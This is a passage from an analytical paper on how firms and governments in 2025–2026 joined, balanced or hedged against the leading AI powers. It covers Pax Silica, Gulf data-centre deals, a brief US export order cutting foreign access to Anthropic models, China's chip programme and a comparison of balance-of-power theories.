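Because companies are forbidden to restrain a leader together, researchers who count coalitions among firms will find many open letters and investment deals but few agreements to restrain a leader. The shortage of such agreements is poor evidence that companies do not want them. Companies can also pass the buck in a way that states cannot, by asking a regulator to act against the leader.

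Congress could relax these limits. Kitson describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. This exemption would help with some safety work but would not clearly allow competitors to agree on how fast to develop AI. President Trump has rejected calls for restrictions on AI, so the companies are unlikely to get the waiver that Amodei wanted.

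### A lead of a few months

No AI developer has been far ahead of its competitors' public models. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in 2026 that China had been up to five years behind the United States in AI but was now only a few months behind. In the July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so the best open models were probably also a few months behind the best closed ones.

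A lead of, say, three months is small unless progress is very fast. If AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead, rising to 41% if it doubles every six months. Levy and Thompson found that Europe's great powers seldom combined against a leading land power until it approached hegemony, so companies that behaved like those states would have had little reason to combine against Anthropic in July. The lack of a clear coalition against it is therefore weak evidence of how companies would treat a developer years ahead.

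Public comparisons can also understate a lead, because developers use their strongest models internally before selling them. Axios reported at the start of August that an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields. Competitors who judged OpenAI by the models it was selling that week would have underestimated the company.

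## How governments have reacted to the leading AI powers

Governments can hurt a leading AI power in ways that companies cannot, such as by funding a rival industry for decades, keeping foreign products out, or withholding minerals and machinery. In 2025 and 2026, most governments were reacting to both the United States, which led in AI, and China, which came second and which many of them feared more.

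### How to code an alignment over AI

The number of governments counted as joining, balancing or hedging can depend on how those terms are defined, so the definitions come first. A government joins a leading AI power if it gives that power something the power wants, such as supplies, investment or a change of policy, or accepts the power's conditions in return for access. It balances if it accepts a real loss, such as worse chips or less trade, to weaken the leader or escape its control. It hedges if it takes what the leader offers while paying for a substitute or keeping up working ties with the leader's rival. Speeches do not count. Each act is coded separately for each power, because a government can join the United States and balance against China by signing a single agreement.

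What a government gives up matters most when judging national AI programmes. Nearly every government wants an AI industry, so funding one does not by itself show that a government is trying to check a leading AI power. Turning down a better foreign product to build a domestic one is much stronger evidence.

### Pax Silica

The largest grouping is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. India joined in February 2026 and the European Union in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries that back a separate statement on AI.

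The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits its signatories to little. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan joint research, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning chips, data centres and models sold together. They set no deadlines, budgets or penalties. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the grouping "very flexible" in IANS's *AI security* (2026). The grouping's projects include $50 million in aid for a logistics platform in Panama and an economic zone in the Philippines.

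A signature is therefore weak evidence of joining. It is somewhat better evidence of a government's stance toward China, because the initiative is meant to help American allies depend less on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). A government that signs because it fears Chinese control of minerals is balancing by Walt's definition, though not by the stricter rule of Kaufman and colleagues.

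Several members have something the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the lithography machines required for the most advanced chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe nevertheless bargains badly, because it has no cohesive policy for its chip industry.

Older alliances explain most of Pax Silica's founding list. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia already had defence treaties with the United States, and Israel and Singapore had cooperated with its armed forces for decades. In December 2025, the Japanese and American governments called their economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation" in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan).

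India is a more informative case because it has no such treaty. Helberg presented India's signing of the Pax Silica declaration as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", by which he meant dependence on China (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Four months later, the US government cut foreigners off from two American models.

### Data centres in the Gulf

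The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia made more substantive deals. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced that the Emirati company G42 would build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle would operate its first gigawatt. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

The UAE had already made a political concession to the United States. G42 had been a customer of the Chinese company Huawei, but under American pressure it removed Huawei's equipment and sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

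Washington has released the reward in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, G42's share would draw about 70 megawatts, less than 2% of the planned campus's power capacity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said allies could have advanced chips if American operators had oversight, according to MLex's *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says*.

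Neither Gulf state faced an American threat, and both expected to gain, so this is bandwagoning for profit in Schweller's sense. Neither has committed exclusively to the United States. China remains a leading trading partner of both, and in February 2025 the UAE also agreed to invest €30–50 billion in a data-centre campus in France.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

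The US government cited national security as the reason for the order, after learning of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had less to do with foreigners than with President Trump's quarrel with Anthropic, and described European customers as "collateral damage". Either way, allies learned that Washington could, without warning, remove a tool they relied on.

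European politicians reacted within a day. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, asked both for Fable 5 back and for faster work on Dutch models. In *'Wake-up call'*, Rennolds (2026) collected seven such reactions from Britain, France and the Netherlands. Most called for stronger domestic technology, and none proposed turning to Chinese models, although several good ones were free to download.

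Governments mostly asked for access. The European Commission said that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said more generally that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

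The G7 summit in Evian began three days after the order. Leaders there discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that European and American companies already used each other's technology and that sharing the best models was in their "mutual interest". Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped to coordinate closely with Washington but said Europe had to catch up, according to The National (2026). Emmanuel Macron, the French president and the summit's host, met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who could not restore access without Washington's permission.

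On 26 June the American government let more than 100 organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick had credited Anthropic's work on the risks, so the allies' lobbying may have made no difference.

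### Closer alignment or independent effort?

On 25 June, with the controls still in force, the European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration. Losing access apparently did not stop Europe from joining, but the pressure may not have caused it to join either, because officials had probably prepared the signature before the order.

The same caution applies to signs of independence. The Commission adopted its Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act, in early June, before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the two policies as compatible, saying that international cooperation would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty.

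After the controls ended, the Commission kept asking for Mythos but said that European law was "not up for negotiation". A UAE official wanted trusted partners to help set the controls instead of having them imposed. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports both statements. It also quotes A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere on what governments had concluded: "We'll build around what we can't" get from the United States. Bhadelia had an interest in saying this, because Cohere sells AI to governments that want an alternative to American suppliers, but the quote describes hedging accurately.

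The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was about eleven weeks after the first American organisations regained access to it.

Britain's access proved no more secure. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release, which gives developers expert help and Britain an early view of the models. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October it dropped its request that developers withhold the models, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days later, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About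 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished American rules left open.

In the short run, governments that lost access mostly tried to regain it. So short a test is more likely to show governments joining the leader than building alternatives, because a government can ask for access in an afternoon, while a competitive model takes years and a chip factory takes longer. Eighteen days was also too short to force anyone to finish a substitute. If the order strengthened support for independence, the evidence should appear in budgets from 2027 onwards.

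An analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the US administration's order fed existing distrust of American technology and wrecked the administration's own plan to sell that technology abroad. The plan let companies form consortia to offer foreign buyers complete packages of American AI. Proposals were due on 30 June, the day the controls ended.

### China's chips, models and offers to other countries

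China is the clearest case of balancing. Its programme began well before the current rivalry over AI. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and in 2017 it announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. Beijing gave the chip fund a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024 and added an AI fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025.

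China satisfies the coding rule because it has refused useful foreign products; spending money alone would not be enough. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The policy was meant to make China less dependent on foreign chips, but it slowed those companies down because they had to use domestic chips that were harder to program and in short supply.

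Chinese developers came within a few months of the best American models in 2026, partly by distillation if American accusations are right. China did much worse in hardware. Epoch AI estimated that it had a low share of computing power, which suggests that domestic production had not made up for the American controls.

China has also looked for followers. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping has since described it as China's answer on behalf of the Global South. He has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, centres for applying AI with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

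These gifts make China more popular without making the United States weaker, so membership is a mild form of aligning with China and hardly counts as balancing against the United States. Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, which suggests that neither yet demands exclusive loyalty.

Open-weight models are a more valuable offer than hosted ones. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its models overnight. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, though China can still stop publishing new ones.

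### Independent programmes in Europe and elsewhere

Other governments have announced large sums for national or regional AI, though they define them so differently that the totals are not comparable.

| Government | Announced funding | What it buys from American companies |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion under InvestAI (2025), including €20 billion for very large data centres | JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
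| South Korea | 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) for a growth fund that includes AI | Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips |
| India | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Most of the 38,000 or so chips it offers to researchers and startups |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing capacity (2024) | Cohere used part of its grant for capacity from CoreWeave, an American firm |

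The European figure is a target, and three-quarters of it was to come from private investors. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024 alone, according to Segal. That year the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three.

Europe's record with chips is a reason to be cautious about its plans. Its first Chips Act, passed in 2023, set a goal of 20% of the world market by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%.

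Under the coding rule, most of these programmes count as hedging. They reduce dependence on American models but increase purchases of American chips, so Washington can still use chips to apply pressure even as it loses the ability to use models. Segal doubts that middle powers can do better if frontier models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital. If AI also speeds up its own development, middle powers might never catch up.

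South Korea came closest to giving something up for independence. It ran a competition to build a national model, and in January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's strongest developers, for using a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The government accepted a weaker field to avoid relying on foreign components, in this case Chinese ones.

### States that deal with both camps

South Korea is also the first of three cases in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a study of what Tran calls technological swing states, which have real technical capacity and enough freedom to deal with both the United States and China. Tran argues that these states benefit because outsiders cannot see how an advanced AI system reaches its answers. If Washington and Beijing cannot verify each other's systems, they need audits and certificates from institutions that both can accept, and a swing state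 can supply them.

Tran describes South Korea's strategy as delay. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. When American export controls threatened the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, Seoul obtained waivers that let the companies keep importing American equipment. The waivers gave them time before they had to choose where to invest billions of dollars. But American officials could withdraw the waivers, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might.

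Singapore aligns with different powers on different issues. Its strengths are data centres, undersea cables and rules for AI, and it can change partners in these areas more easily than South Korea can move a chip factory. India tries to shift the debate itself. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, which made it a spokesman for poorer countries while it deepened its technical cooperation with the United States.

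All three states then signed the Pax Silica declaration, South Korea and Singapore as founders. They were probably still hedging, since Samsung and SK Hynix kept their Chinese factories and Singapore still dealt with both powers. If so, the declaration requires too little of its signatories to interfere with hedging. A researcher who coded only signatures would therefore classify all three states as joiners, though coding trade would make them hedgers.

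Tran is more convincing about what these states want than about what they have achieved. Tran chose three cases to illustrate the argument and does not claim to prove that these states' position gave them influence. Tran shows that other governments adopted Singapore's and India's language, but not that Washington or Beijing changed a decision because of it. Tran also credits South Korea with a favoured place in the American chip-export rules of January 2025. The Trump administration scrapped those rules that May, before they took effect, which shows that a swing state can bargain well and still lose what it gained when its partner changes policy.

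### Governments and their own companies

The order of 12 June was also an act against an American company. Theories of balancing concern actors with no authority above them, so the term does not fit a government restraining a developer under its own authority. Anthropic can sue, lobby or complain, and it objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new model releases, but it obeyed within hours. A foreign government could have achieved the same result only through a war or a very effective cyberattack.

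American officials had several other ways to control AI companies. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal notes that the armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran at the time. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets a president make companies put government orders first.

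By July the US administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. It was also finishing a framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned whether the framework was truly voluntary. In October the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

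The Commerce Department combines control with cooperation. It imposed the June order, but it also promotes American AI abroad and tests developers' models by agreement. NIST, its standards agency, announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Segal writes that there is little question the Communist Party is in command in China, although companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's. Segal considers this stable relationship between party and companies an advantage over the United States, where nobody has settled who governs AI.

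Other countries therefore cannot judge a leading company's intentions separately from its government's. Europeans who trusted Anthropic still lost access to its models. If Washington's actions against Anthropic count as balancing, there was a good deal of it in 2026, but those actions do not show how states respond to a leader they cannot command.

### How the three theories score

Waltz did not claim to predict individual alignments. The table therefore tests the simplest version of his argument, that secondary states join the weaker side.

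| What governments did | Waltz | Walt | Schweller | Existing alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China built its own chips and models | Right | Right | Right | No prediction |
| American treaty allies signed Pax Silica | Wrong | Right | Partly right | Right |
| India signed Pax Silica | Wrong | Right | Partly right | No prediction |
| The UAE and Saudi Arabia took American chips on American terms | Wrong | No prediction | Right | Partly right |
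| Allies asked for access after the June order | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Right |
| Kazakhstan joined both groupings | Wrong | Partly right | Partly right | No prediction |

China's programme does not help to choose between the theories, because China was weaker than the United States, had reason to feel threatened by it, and wanted a higher position.

Waltz's argument that states balance against the strongest power is a poor fit for how other governments have behaved. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 and China had 15%, yet no major American ally moved towards China. The European and Asian programmes could be the start of slow balancing against the United States, as Waltz would probably say, but those governments are building them largely with American chips.

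Waltz's prediction that states balance against the strongest power has more support if states are weighted by capacity instead of counted equally. On those 2025 figures, China, which was opposing the US lead, held 60% of the capacity outside the United States. Epoch AI's lower estimate for China would reduce that share.

Walt's theory best explains which side most governments took. Japan and India fear China more than the United States, and both signed. The theory has more trouble explaining how allies reacted to the June order. The United States had just shown that it was able and willing to harm its allies, which should have made them more wary, but they mainly responded by asking for closer cooperation. Walt could answer that the harm was brief and that Europe still needed American protection against Russia. That may be right, but it explains the choice by an older military threat rather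 than by anything about AI.

Schweller's theory explains the Gulf deals and the requests for access, because in both cases governments wanted a share of what the leader had. It is less accurate about which governments would want a share most. Schweller expects dissatisfied states to join for profit, but the governments that pressed hardest for access to Mythos were rich and satisfied, and most of them wanted it to defend their banks and power grids. The organisation that China proposed would be a better test, because its membership would show whether states with grievances against the present order are the ones that join.

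Treaty allies are a weak test of Walt's theory, because nearly everything it predicts about them could have been predicted from a 2015 list of alliances, without any information about AI. Governments whose choices over AI departed from their earlier habits are a better test, and the UAE is the best example. It had hosted American forces for years while buying Huawei's equipment, so military ties had not been enough to make it choose between the United States and China. It gave up the Chinese equipment when its access to American AI chips and investment depended on doing so.
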